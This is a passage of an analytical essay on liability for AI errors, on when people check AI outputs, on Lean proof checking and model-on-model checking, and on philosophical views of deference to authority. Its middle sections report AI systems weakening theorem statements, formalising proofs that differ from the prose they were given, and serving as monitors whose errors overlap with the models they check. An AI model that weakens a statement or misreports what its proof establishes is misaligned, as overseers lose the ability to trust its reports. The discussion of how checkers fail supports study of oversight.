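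The doctor in the example cares little about her reputation, but Proposition 1 deals with experts who care a lot. Suppose instead that a bad operation causes her a reputational loss of 50, even when the developer compensates the patient, and that a check costs 2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. At a reliability of 0.7, developer liability still leads to too little checking, because she follows the advice unchecked while a fully liable doctor would check it. At 0.3, it leads to too much checking. She checks the advice and sometimes operates, while a fully liable doctor would prescribe the drug because advice this poor can't justify surgery. Developer liability can also make experts too cautious. A doctor who knows she won't check, and who fears for her reputation, may refuse to use a system that a liable doctor would have used with care.

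### Paying only if the doctor checked

A third rule is meant to encourage both kinds of effort. The expert is liable for any harm unless she checks, in which case the developer is liable. This gives her a strong incentive to check, which in the model is often too strong.

Suppose reliability is 0.8 and the original doctor's checks catch half of all hallucinations. If she is always liable, a check is worth about 1.6 to her but costs 2, so she doesn't check. Under the conditional rule, a check is worth about 3.8 because it also protects her from liability for the errors it misses. She therefore checks, even though the value of the errors caught is still less than the cost of checking.

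The problem gets worse if a court can establish that she checked but not what she found. The check is then worth about 4.5 to her, because she can pay for it, operate whatever it shows, and leave the developer liable for any harm. A hospital that accepts a ticked box as proof of review creates the same incentive.

Proposition 4 compares all three rules when a court can verify that a check took place. Expert liability can then be strictly best only if checking is worthwhile, reliability is in the middle range, the expert's reputation matters little, and the court can't see the result of the check. At high reliability, ordinary developer liability is best again, because under the conditional rule experts stop checking and the developer escapes liability. The paper adds that proving all this in court may cost more than it is worth.

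### Where the model fits and where it doesn't

Much of the case for developer liability depends on customers being unable to see how accurate a system is. If they could, they would pay more for a better one, and expert liability would produce the right amount of both checking and investment. Trustworthy published error rates could therefore partly replace developer liability. But buyers cannot yet price a hallucination rate that halves and then returns to its old value within a day or so, as OpenAI's did for Astra.

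The model also applies to people who ask for themselves. The woman on warfarin would suffer the bleed, so she already has as much reason to check as full liability could give her. De Chiara and colleagues show that when the user bears all the harm, making her formally liable has the same effect as having no liability. By this reasoning, terms of use that hold her responsible don't make her more careful, and to the extent that courts enforce them, they remove the developer's reason to improve.

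Some developers accept liability voluntarily. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over material its AI generated. Judging by the model, such a promise can attract customers and also commit the company to reducing the problem, since it will have to pay for what it doesn't fix.

The results depend on several assumptions. Everyone in the model can afford to pay damages, there is one developer, and it can reduce the damages it owes only by improving the AI or pricing customers out. A real developer could also have the chatbot refuse medical questions, which would leave some users worse off. In the model, the doctor also knows how reliable the AI is and how good she is at checking it. If she instead believed its reliability was 0.95 when it was 0.8, she would skip a worthwhile check, and surgery on the AI's advice would harm about four times as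 many patients as she expected.

Researchers could test much of this by giving professionals the same cases and the same AI advice, randomly varying the share of losses they pay and the reliability of the advice, and recording who checks. If the model is right, checking will fall faster than the share of the loss and stop well before that share reaches zero. The EU's new product liability rules might provide evidence about developers, because the rules cover injury but not purely financial loss. If courts apply them to chatbot answers, we would expect developers to improve medical answers more than financial ones. The comparison would be imperfect because developers have other reasons to put medicine first.

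### Why similar workers behave so differently

Many people use AI as employees, and their employer bears most of the loss from a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and accept the result, or give it to an AI and check the result. Liability enters the model under another name, as the loss the worker suffers when the task fails.

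In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. The AI is free to use. Suppose the time and effort of doing the task by hand amount to a loss of 2.5 for the worker, of which the employer counts only 30%, or 0.75.

If the worker hands the task over without checking, the chance of success falls by 10 percentage points. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker, who therefore loses 1.4 on average but saves 2.5 in effort, for a net gain of 1.1. Success is worth 26 more than failure to the employer, which loses 2.6 on average and saves 0.75, leaving it 1.85 worse off. The worker can skip the check without being lazy or mistaken, because they bear less of the loss than the employer does.

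Checking could close this gap. The worker chooses an amount of effort *s* between 0 and 1, which reduces the worker's payoff by *s*, and catches an AI error with probability 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*), where α (alpha) measures skill at spotting errors. After catching an error, the worker redoes the task by hand, which is worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8. The AI makes an error 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per task. The first bit of effort raises the chance of detection at a rate of 2α, so it is worth 5.6α per unit of effort. Workers therefore check only if α is above 1/5.6, or about 0.18.

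Checking rises smoothly from zero as α increases above 0.18, but the employer breaks even on the AI only when α reaches about 0.37. Between those two levels, the worker checks the AI's outputs but catches too few errors for the employer to gain from using it. At an α of 0.3, for example, the worker catches about 23% of the errors.

The sharp differences come from the decision to use the AI at all. In the basic model, each task a worker hands over brings the same net gain or loss, so it makes sense to hand over all of them or none. For example, two workers who are both too poor at checking to bother might need 1.39 and 1.41 units of effort to do a task by hand, just either side of the break-even point of 1.4. The slightly quicker worker does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time, while the other gives everything to the AI and succeeds 65% of the time. A manager seeing these results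 would probably guess there was a large difference in ability or attitude.

Being better at checking can also make a worker's results worse. Suppose a worker's cost of doing a task by hand is 1.2. If their checking skill α is just under 0.27, they avoid the AI and succeed about 75% of the time. If it is just over 0.27, they hand over every task, catch about a quarter of the AI's errors, and succeed about 72% of the time. At that skill level, the AI is worth using for the worker but not for the employer.

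A better AI can have the same effect. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker with the same cost of 1.2 and little skill at checking stops working by hand and accepts whatever the AI produces, so their own success rate falls from 75% to 70%. A worker who wrongly believes the AI has improved will also switch, and will succeed only 65% of the time. De Chiara's doctor stopped checking when the AI improved, which was efficient because she carried the full loss. The employee doesn't carry the full loss, so the switch may not be worthwhile for anyone else.

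Heavier penalties have limits as a remedy. To stop a worker with no skill at checking from handing the task over, the employer would have to raise the worker's loss from failure from 6 to 17. The worker would then expect to lose even by doing the task by hand, and would want higher pay or another job. The employer could instead reward checking itself. If it paid back a fifth of the cost of the effort, workers would start checking at an α of 0.14 instead of 0.18. But it would have to observe real effort, the same difficulty courts face under the conditional rule.

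Huang and colleagues show that the jumps are less abrupt if delegation gets steadily harder as more work is handed over, or if tasks vary in difficulty. Real offices probably have both features, so the regions where AI helps or hurts are more believable than the sharp boundaries between them.

They also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible conditions. The clinician was right 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI, and the AI alone was right 36.8% of the time. From this they infer that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors. But with only 38 cases, the difference between 39.5% and 36.8% is a single X-ray. They also left out cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI answer, because the model doesn't account for that mistake. They present the exercise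 as an illustration, and it is too limited to be more than one.

A proper test would measure how fast each worker does the task by hand and how well they spot planted errors, then let them choose how to use the AI. If the model is right, workers just above and just below the break-even point should behave very differently despite their similar measured abilities.

### If AI gets cheaper faster than checking does

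Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply a similar argument to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). They expect the cost of having AI do a task to fall quickly, and the cost of having a person check the result to fall slowly or not at all.

They write the cost of automating a task as *H* / [*K*(*A* + *P*)], in slightly simplified notation. *H* now stands for how complex and ill-defined the task is, *K* for computing power, and *A* and *P* for public and private knowledge. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost of checking is *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time it takes for a mistake to show, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programmer learns in milliseconds that code won't compile, but an investor may wait years to learn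 that a company was a bad investment. More experienced experts can judge sooner, but if wages rise in proportion to experience, each check costs the same.

A firm automates a task when AI is cheaper than a worker, and it can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its budget for that task. Tasks that meet both conditions are safe to automate. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check are dangerous, because a firm may automate them anyway. Catalini and his co-authors argue that competition pushes firms to do this, since firms keep the savings while customers and the public bear much of the risk. The firm then faces the same problem as the employee in Huang's model.

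The paper's main measure of the danger is the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. This gap can understate the problem. Suppose AI can affordably do 60 tasks out of 100 and people can affordably check 50, but only 30 tasks are in both groups. The gap is 10 percentage points, yet firms could automate 30 tasks that nobody can afford to check. The paper also defines a more useful measure, the share of tasks that AI can do affordably and people can also check affordably.

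They propose using liability to make firms bear the rare but very large losses that unchecked AI could cause. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) repeats this recommendation. They also expect companies to compete by guaranteeing results, which they call "liability-as-a-service". A company that insures AI outputs has to know how often they fail, so it would have a financial reason to check them or pay somebody who can.

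Their prediction that checking will become the main bottleneck seems to contradict De Chiara's result that good AI makes checking unnecessary. Part of the explanation is that neither of the two cost formulas includes the AI's error rate. In both, a system that is wrong once in a million times costs as much to check as one that is wrong once in ten, and a lower error rate could matter only by shrinking the firm's budget for checking. If the error rate falls tenfold but people use AI a hundred times as much, there will still be ten times as many errors, although each output will be less worth checking than before. Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the size of the possible harm. If the harm to the patient from a bad operation in De Chiara's example were 10,000 instead of 100, a liable doctor would not operate on unchecked advice even at a reliability of 0.95. A perfect check would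 be worth about 9.6 to her, because it would let her operate safely on most of the patients for whom the AI recommends surgery, so she would pay 2 for it.

Unlike the other two models, this one includes learning. Experience grows with the product of education and practice, and fades over time. If AI takes over all the routine work that juniors used to do, practice falls to zero, and no amount of education makes up for it. Simulated practice could replace the lost work if it is realistic enough. As evidence, the paper cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding of a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This supports the claim that juniors are getting less practice, but doesn't show whether they will be worse at checking.

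Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, liked the paper's ideas but suspected that AI had written parts of it. He thought the economic theory seemed more for show than to support the argument, though he admitted he had no way of knowing. The paper thanks ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. His criticism of the theory is partly fair, because the equations mostly restate the assumption that computing power grows quickly and human attention doesn't. They are useful for showing what to measure. Firms could record how many hours they spend checking each AI output and what share they never check, and researchers could give the same planted errors to each year's new recruits to see whether they catch fewer. The claim that checking grows slowly also assumes that people have to do it.

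### What else a check might be worth

All three models assume there is a right answer that somebody will eventually learn. Surgery goes well or badly, and a task succeeds or fails. Huang and his co-authors allow for partly correct work, but someone still has to score it. If a chatbot gives a one-sided answer about the minimum wage, no later event proves it wrong, and no court can easily put a price on the harm. Liability would do little to make the developer or the user check such an answer more carefully.

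In these models, a check also has value only for the errors it catches. Someone who cares about epistemic autonomy might want to judge the reasons for herself even if the AI is nearly always right. This preference is easy to add to the models. If the doctor would give up 1.3 per case to form her own judgement, a perfect check is worth slightly more than 2 to her when the AI's reliability is 0.95, and she keeps checking. Measuring this preference in real people is harder. Researchers could offer users a choice between a reliable verdict and the evidence behind it, and measure how much time or money they would give up for the evidence.

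Checking also keeps people in practice, which can matter even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose the fully liable doctor catches 80% of hallucinations. When the AI's reliability is 0.8, a check is worth about 2.5 to her, more than the 2 she gives up to do it. The AI improves to 0.95, so she stops checking, and after a few years without practice she would catch only 60%. Then an update makes the AI worse, as one did to GPT-4o in 2025, and its reliability drops back to 0.8. A check is now worth about 1.9 to her, so she doesn't start again, even though the AI is no better than when she used to check it.

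## Can software do the checking for us?

Catalini and colleagues expected checking to hold back the use of AI because people are slow at it, and De Chiara's doctor skipped checks that took too much effort. Software that checked outputs quickly and with little effort would ease both problems. Some already exists, but what the user still has to trust depends on the kind of software. A proof checker confirms each step of a mathematical argument by fixed rules, so the user doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the argument. A second language model can be used to assess the first model's answer, but its assessment may be wrong for the same reason as the answer.

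### How a proof checker works

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013 as a way to prove that programs are correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A complete Lean proof can be two lines long:

```
theorem avoid (NSAID Avoid : Prop) (rule : NSAID → Avoid)
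    (fact : NSAID) : Avoid := rule fact
```

`NSAID` stands for the claim that ibuprofen is an NSAID, and `Avoid` stands for the claim that the woman on warfarin should avoid it. The proof assumes `rule`, which says that if ibuprofen is an NSAID, she should avoid it, and `fact`, which says that it is one. The conclusion comes just before the `:=` sign and the proof just after it. Lean treats a proof of "if A, then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. It therefore confirms that `rule` takes a proof of the claim that `fact` proves, and that the result is a proof of the conclusion. If the author had written `fact rule`, Lean would have rejected it. Longer proofs consist of many steps as mechanical as this one.

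The part of Lean that makes the final check is called the kernel. It has only about 5,000 lines of code, according to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), so experts can audit it. The software around it, which helps people and AI systems write proofs, runs to millions of lines and may well contain bugs, but a faulty proof still has to pass the kernel's check. Anyone can run the kernel on their own computer, and the check is the same whether the proof came from a professor, a chatbot or a company with a product to sell.

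A Lean file can run without errors and still not prove what its author claims. Lean lets authors add axioms, assumptions it accepts without proof, and define new commands that change how it reads the text. *AXLE* (2026) describes a tool that guards against this. The user supplies the statement in a separate file, and the tool accepts a proof only if it proves that statement using no axioms beyond a short standard list. Some proofs written in good faith also require extra trust. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) takes two published results as axioms and runs 25 checking programs outside the kernel, the core of Lean that checks proofs, so its readers have to trust those results and Lean's compiler as well.

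### What the proofs of November 2026 leave to people

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how much arithmetic certain calculations need. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables give longer formulas, but the determinant has a shortcut. The theorem shows that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

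Anthropic's paper on the VP ≠ VNP problem is 70 pages long, lists Claude as its only author and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that no mathematician had gone through the whole proof when it came out. That would be a good reason to wait before relying on a medical answer, but here Lean's kernel had already checked every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers this considerably more than a journal would normally demand (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

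People still have to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one in the paper, with no extra conditions or altered definitions. This is much less work than reading 73,000 lines, because it involves only the statement and the definitions it depends on, such as what counts as a permanent. But it does take expertise to know, for example, that a correct statement has to exclude number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are the same in those systems, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

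*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) uses a school theorem to show how a formal statement can go wrong. The theorem says that for any two non-negative numbers, the square root of their product is at most their average. For 4 and 9, the root is 6 and the average is 6.5. In the Lean statement, an AI system might require both numbers to be "at least 1" instead of "at least 0". Lean would also accept a proof of this version, although it leaves out pairs such as ½ and 3. Somebody who saw only the theorem's name and the word "verified" would not notice the change.

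They also audited a public project on faster ways to multiply large whole numbers. Five of its ten sub-projects were labeled "Proved" and had no gaps in their proofs. Three of those proved the full claim, and the other two proved only special cases. In a separate session, an AI model produced 21 correct theorems, but none addressed the actual target.

AI can help compare statements, but that again requires trusting a model. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed as faithful were weakened. GPT-6 Sol never passed a weakened statement, but it passed only 52.4% of the faithful ones. A team using Sol would have to check the other half itself, but it would still save work.

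A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 with a wrong proof, which factorised it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead wrote a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the code compiled. They found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five.

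Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. That is enough for readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone borrowing an intermediate estimate from the paper for their own work can rely only on the Lean version of it. Aaronson is impatient with critics who call such a proof false because of small differences between the Lean and the prose, and he is right if the question is whether the theorem is true.

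The kernel also can't determine whether a result is worth having or help anyone understand it. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) suggests that reviewers use the time they save to judge whether a result is significant and its proof insightful. Insight may be hard to extract. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a few days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 600 days to finish. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, writes that most of OpenAI's recent papers were hard to read even for experts, and expects people to produce readable versions eventually. His co-blogger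 has already got a better-written version of one of them by asking Claude.

### Tests, quotations and everything else

Software tests offer a weaker certificate of the same sort, because they check only a sample of the cases a proof would cover. Suppose an AI system writes a program that converts a child's weight into a dose. A nurse can run it on 20 weights and compare the results with a printed table. She has to trust the table but not the AI, and the program may still fail at a weight she didn't try. If the AI also wrote the tests, it may have made the same mistake in both, such as reading pounds as kilograms, in which case the program will pass despite the error.

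A program can also compare a quotation with its source, letter by letter. Given the texts, it would have found the invented quotations in the Nebraska divorce brief in seconds. It would not catch real words quoted misleadingly. For example, the quotation "take ibuprofen with warfarin" would pass the check if the source were a leaflet that warns "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin". The user also has to trust that the source is genuine and accurate.

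Most answers people seek from chatbots don't have even this kind of certificate. In the two-line proof, Lean took the rule and the fact about ibuprofen as given. It can confirm that the advice follows from them, but the woman needs to know whether they are true and whether anything else about her matters more. Pharmacologists answer such questions with trials and case reports, and the next trial may change the answer. News depends on what witnesses and reporters say. A program can confirm that a newspaper printed a claim but not that the event happened. A program can also check a treaty's date and wording, but explaining why the treaty failed requires weighing evidence, and historians weigh it differently.

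Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much of a model's usefulness comes from habits of judgement that it picked up in training and that nobody wrote down, so there is no document to check them against. They propose that AI systems write out this reasoning, much like the audit trail Marchal and colleagues call for, so that people can approve or reject it and pass the result on to later users. One careful check could then serve many people, but later users would have to take the approver's word for it and couldn't rerun the check mechanically, as they can with Lean.

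### One model checking another

When an output has no certificate, people increasingly ask a second model to check it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this "a default instrument of AI oversight". Developers use models to grade tests, filter training data and monitor other models in use. Oumi's figures for Google's AI Overviews also came from AI graders. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some British business leaders check one AI with another, and that 56% of those surveyed had based a major decision on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

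A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A checker that catches 80% of errors, whatever their cause, finds 40 and leaves 10, or 1% of all answers. But if the checker would make half of those errors itself, perhaps because both models were trained on the same outdated guideline, it misses those 25 and catches 80% of the other 25. That leaves 30 errors, or 3%. If it also wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, it discards 95 of the 950.

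| Of 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong | Independent checker | Checker with half the blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 40 | 20 |
| Errors left | 10 | 30 |
| Right answers wrongly rejected | 95 | 95 |
| Share of warnings that are false | 70% | 83% |

Somebody has to deal with the false warnings. A user who finds that four in five warnings are wrong will probably start to ignore them.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the overlap. If one model accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and another accepts a share *p*₂, the share that both accept is

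*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where ρ now stands for the correlation between their errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always coincide. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With no correlation, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.25, both accept 8%, so once the first model has accepted a false claim, the second accepts it 40% of the time instead of 20%. A checker like that would cut the 5% error rate to 2%. A correlation of 0.5 gives the 3% in the example.

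They measured the correlation by having 15 models that anyone can download judge thousands of true and false claims. For the models' yes-or-no verdicts, the correlation averaged about 0.25, which suggests that the realistic figure lies between the two columns of the table. On three of their datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The test conditions probably raised these rates, since half of the claims were false by design, the models had to answer without reasoning first, and some of the models were very small. On a set of simple factual statements, less than 3% of what both models accepted was false.

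The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a checker from another developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same basic design. They are also more correlated between accurate models, so better models won't necessarily be more independent. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their words, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with a second way of reading the verdicts it was slightly higher. The formula helps to explain this. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces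 the share that both accept only about half as much as improving both models so that they each accept 15%.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, are more favourable to using a checker from a different model family. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured verifier gain. This is the share of right answers among those the checker accepts, minus the share among all answers. In the table's example, the gain would be 3.8 percentage points for the independent checker and 1.6 for the other. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in another family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a closely related model had produced it.

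The two studies tested different kinds of checking. Lu and colleagues had models reason about other models' answers, so a checker could recognise and favour its own style of argument, and the largest contrast was with models checking themselves. Gorbett and colleagues compared two different models' verdicts on fixed claims. Together, the studies suggest that asking a chatbot "are you sure?" achieves little, that asking another company's model is better, and that the second model's accuracy matters more than who made it.

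The gains were largest on mathematics and logic. Someone who couldn't solve a Sudoku can still easily check a completed one, but a model that has never learned about a drug interaction can't discover it by reasoning for longer. Models that reason before they answer also do some of this checking unprompted, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from one such family, Qwen3.

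Adding more models to the panel helps less than one might hope because their errors overlap. Gorbett and colleagues cite an estimate that nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much independent information as two. The overlap may be even greater in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of the models' correlation must come from the events themselves, since a surprising result makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figure also comes from different questions, so the comparison is inexact.

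A user who doesn't know the right answer can still catch some errors by also asking a chatbot the opposite question. If a model agrees both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, one of its answers must be wrong, and the user can see this without knowing any arithmetic. The woman on warfarin could ask in one conversation whether ibuprofen is safe for her and in another whether it is dangerous. If the chatbot said yes both times, she would know not to rely on it. She would learn much less from consistent answers, because a model can be consistently wrong.

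Liu and colleagues object that this approach is "AI evaluating AI, with no external ground truth". The objection is strongest when the checker relies only on its own training. A checker that opens the current warfarin leaflet has evidence the first model may have lacked, and it can catch errors both models would make from memory. But if both models search the web and find the same fictional company's website, they will again agree on false information.

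### Whose checker is it?

The developer can supply a checker with the chatbot. This requires no effort from the user, but the checker will often be the same model or a close relative, and the company decides what it flags. Since false warnings annoy customers and true ones make the product look bad, the company has some reason to make the checker too lenient. A pharmacy chain can instead buy a checker from another supplier and connect it to its own drug database. The chain has a reason to make the checker strict if it would have to pay damages when a wrong answer causes a bleed.

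The woman could also have a checking agent of her own, a program that reads every medical answer she receives and looks for problems. This would give her some control. She could tell it to use her national medicines agency rather than internet forums, ask for more caution about blood thinners than about hay fever, and replace it if it performed poorly. Its supplier would have nothing to gain from defending the chatbot's answer.

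But she would be no better able to judge the agent than she was to judge the chatbot, and to that extent she would only shift her dependence from one system to another. If the agent raises no objection, she can't tell whether the answer is right or both systems are wrong. Many such agents will probably run on the same few companies' models, so even an agent from a different brand may expose her to the same company's errors.

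How much the agent helps depends on what it shows her. If it only replies "this answer is wrong", she has two conflicting answers and no way to choose between them. If it shows her the sentence in the warfarin leaflet that warns against NSAIDs, adds that ibuprofen is one, and links to the page, she can confirm both points in a minute without having to trust the agent. Software like this makes her own check faster but doesn't replace it. It works only when a short passage settles the question. If the agent disagreed with the chatbot about whether she should change her treatment, she would have to rely more on the agent's judgment.

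### Will people still need to check?

Software can already check the steps of a proof for us. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project with AI-written proofs in which no person reviewed any proof. Reviewers only had to check whether the proof checker's kernel had accepted each proof and whether the statement it proved was the intended one.

For other outputs, the best argument that AI checkers will replace people is that people are so bad at checking. The junior clinicians who read GPT-4o's medical text caught 15.8% of its hallucinations. In the worked example, even the checker that shares half the chatbot's blind spots catches 40%, and it doesn't get tired. If those were the real figures, a hospital that insisted on a human reader instead of the model would let more errors through.

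The usual reply is that somebody has to answer for the result, and a model can't lose a licence or compensate a patient. In *Checking, checking*, Sandle (2026) considers it sensible and necessary to keep people involved in AI-driven decisions, but warns organisations not to treat human oversight as a guaranteed safeguard.

Patients need someone to hold responsible, but that doesn't require a person to read every output. The Munich court held Google responsible for its AI Overviews without expecting an employee to approve each one. A hospital could accept liability for notes that only software had checked, which would give it good reason to choose the software that misses the fewest errors. Having a doctor sign notes whose errors she can't find would give patients someone to sue without making them safer.

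A stronger reason to keep people checking is that comparing two models' verdicts can never show how often both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that contradictions set a minimum for the number of shared errors, but without some known answers, we cannot rule out that everything the models agree on is false. Someone has to establish at least some answers by other means, such as a laboratory result, an official record or a careful expert.

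This need not take much work. If experts investigated 200 randomly chosen answers that both models had accepted and found six errors, the true error rate would probably be between 1% and 6%, whether the system had given ten thousand answers or ten million. The experts would have to be much better at finding errors than the junior clinicians, who at their usual rate would have noticed one of the six and reported an error rate of 0.5%.

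Software can also direct people to the answers most likely to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a program to rank claims that two models had both accepted by how likely they were to be false. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the claims in the top tenth of this ranking were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. The ranking worked much less well on kinds of claims that were not in the training data, so a hospital would have to keep checking some answers at random to find out which errors the program was missing.

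## Does relying on someone else's checks reduce epistemic autonomy?

The woman on warfarin believes something because of a check she didn't make, whether software, a developer or a pharmacist made it. Philosophers were arguing about people in her position long before chatbots. Most accept that such people have to rely on others, but they disagree about what should then happen to a person's own reasons and what she needs to know about whoever she relies on.

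Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) opens with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car's carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that a layperson in this position can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. The layperson's reasons are about the expert and do not strengthen the case for the claim itself, so the chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence.

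Relying on an expert can be rational even if the layperson could never do the research or understand it. Hardwig doubts that he could ever learn enough mathematics to follow the case for relativity. A person who tried to be independent about everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs, so "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". He holds that a patient whose doctors disagree shouldn't read up on the illness and then make his own diagnosis. The patient can ask other doctors which of his doctors is better, but then he is relying on the doctors he asks.

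Hardwig allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Other experts can worry less about this because they can test the argument itself. A company that sells the model it tests has an obvious stake in the results, so its users have a reason to want someone else's assessment as well.

His chain fits the ibuprofen question quite well, because it ends with researchers who studied the two drugs. The chatbot is the doubtful link, since it may misreport what they found. The chain fits the AI-written proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis less well. That proof is 17.4 million lines long, so probably nobody has all of it in their head, and the chain ends with a mechanical check that anyone can rerun. At least in mathematics, then, trust may not have to end with a person who holds the evidence.

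### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that if someone is an authority for me on a question, the fact that they believe an answer replaces my other reasons about it rather than adding to them. Philosophers call this preemption. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she holds that it is justified when I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out myself. She argues that because this judgement is my own, deference is compatible with autonomy and even follows from it. A self-governing person who saw that her pharmacist knew better, but still went with her own guess, would be acting against her own judgement.

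In a passage of her 2012 book quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski writes that the reason to believe an authority also doesn't depend on what the authority says. If the woman had properly accepted the chatbot as an authority, its answer that ibuprofen was fine would have given her as much reason to take the pill as the opposite answer would have given her not to.

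The main argument for preemption, from the political philosopher Joseph Raz, is about track records. Suppose the woman and her pharmacist each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about medicines. He gets 95% right, she gets 70% right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 320 questions, and he is right on 285 of those. If she always defers to him, she gets 950 right. If she gives his view extra weight but still goes with her own in a quarter of the disagreements, and she is no more likely to be right in those than in the rest, she gets about 888.

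Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that always following an authority doesn't require anyone to set their own reasons aside. The woman could still weigh her own reasons and find that the pharmacist's word always outweighs them, and her score would be the same 950. Lackey adds that some policies do better than constant deference, such as following the authority except when one knows the authority is wrong.

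That policy is certainly better if people can tell when they know. Suppose the woman overrules the pharmacist on only 20 of the disagreements, when she remembers something definite. If she is right on 15 of them, her total rises to 960, but if she is right on only 5, it falls to 940. Overruling raises her total only if she is right more than half the time she does it, and feeling certain doesn't guarantee that. Lackey has shown that Raz's argument doesn't establish preemption, but someone with poor judgement about her own knowledge might still do better by behaving as if it did.

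Lackey also objects that preemption makes it hard to reject an absurd instruction. Zagzebski answers that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour would trust the doctor less than her own belief that the dose is too high, and would stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient has to compare the number with what she already knows to notice that it is absurd, which is weighing evidence. Preemption also gives odd results when the layperson and the authority already agree, a difficulty associated with *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*. A nurse who understands why ibuprofen and warfarin are dangerous together would have to replace that understanding with the pharmacist's word as her reason for believing it.

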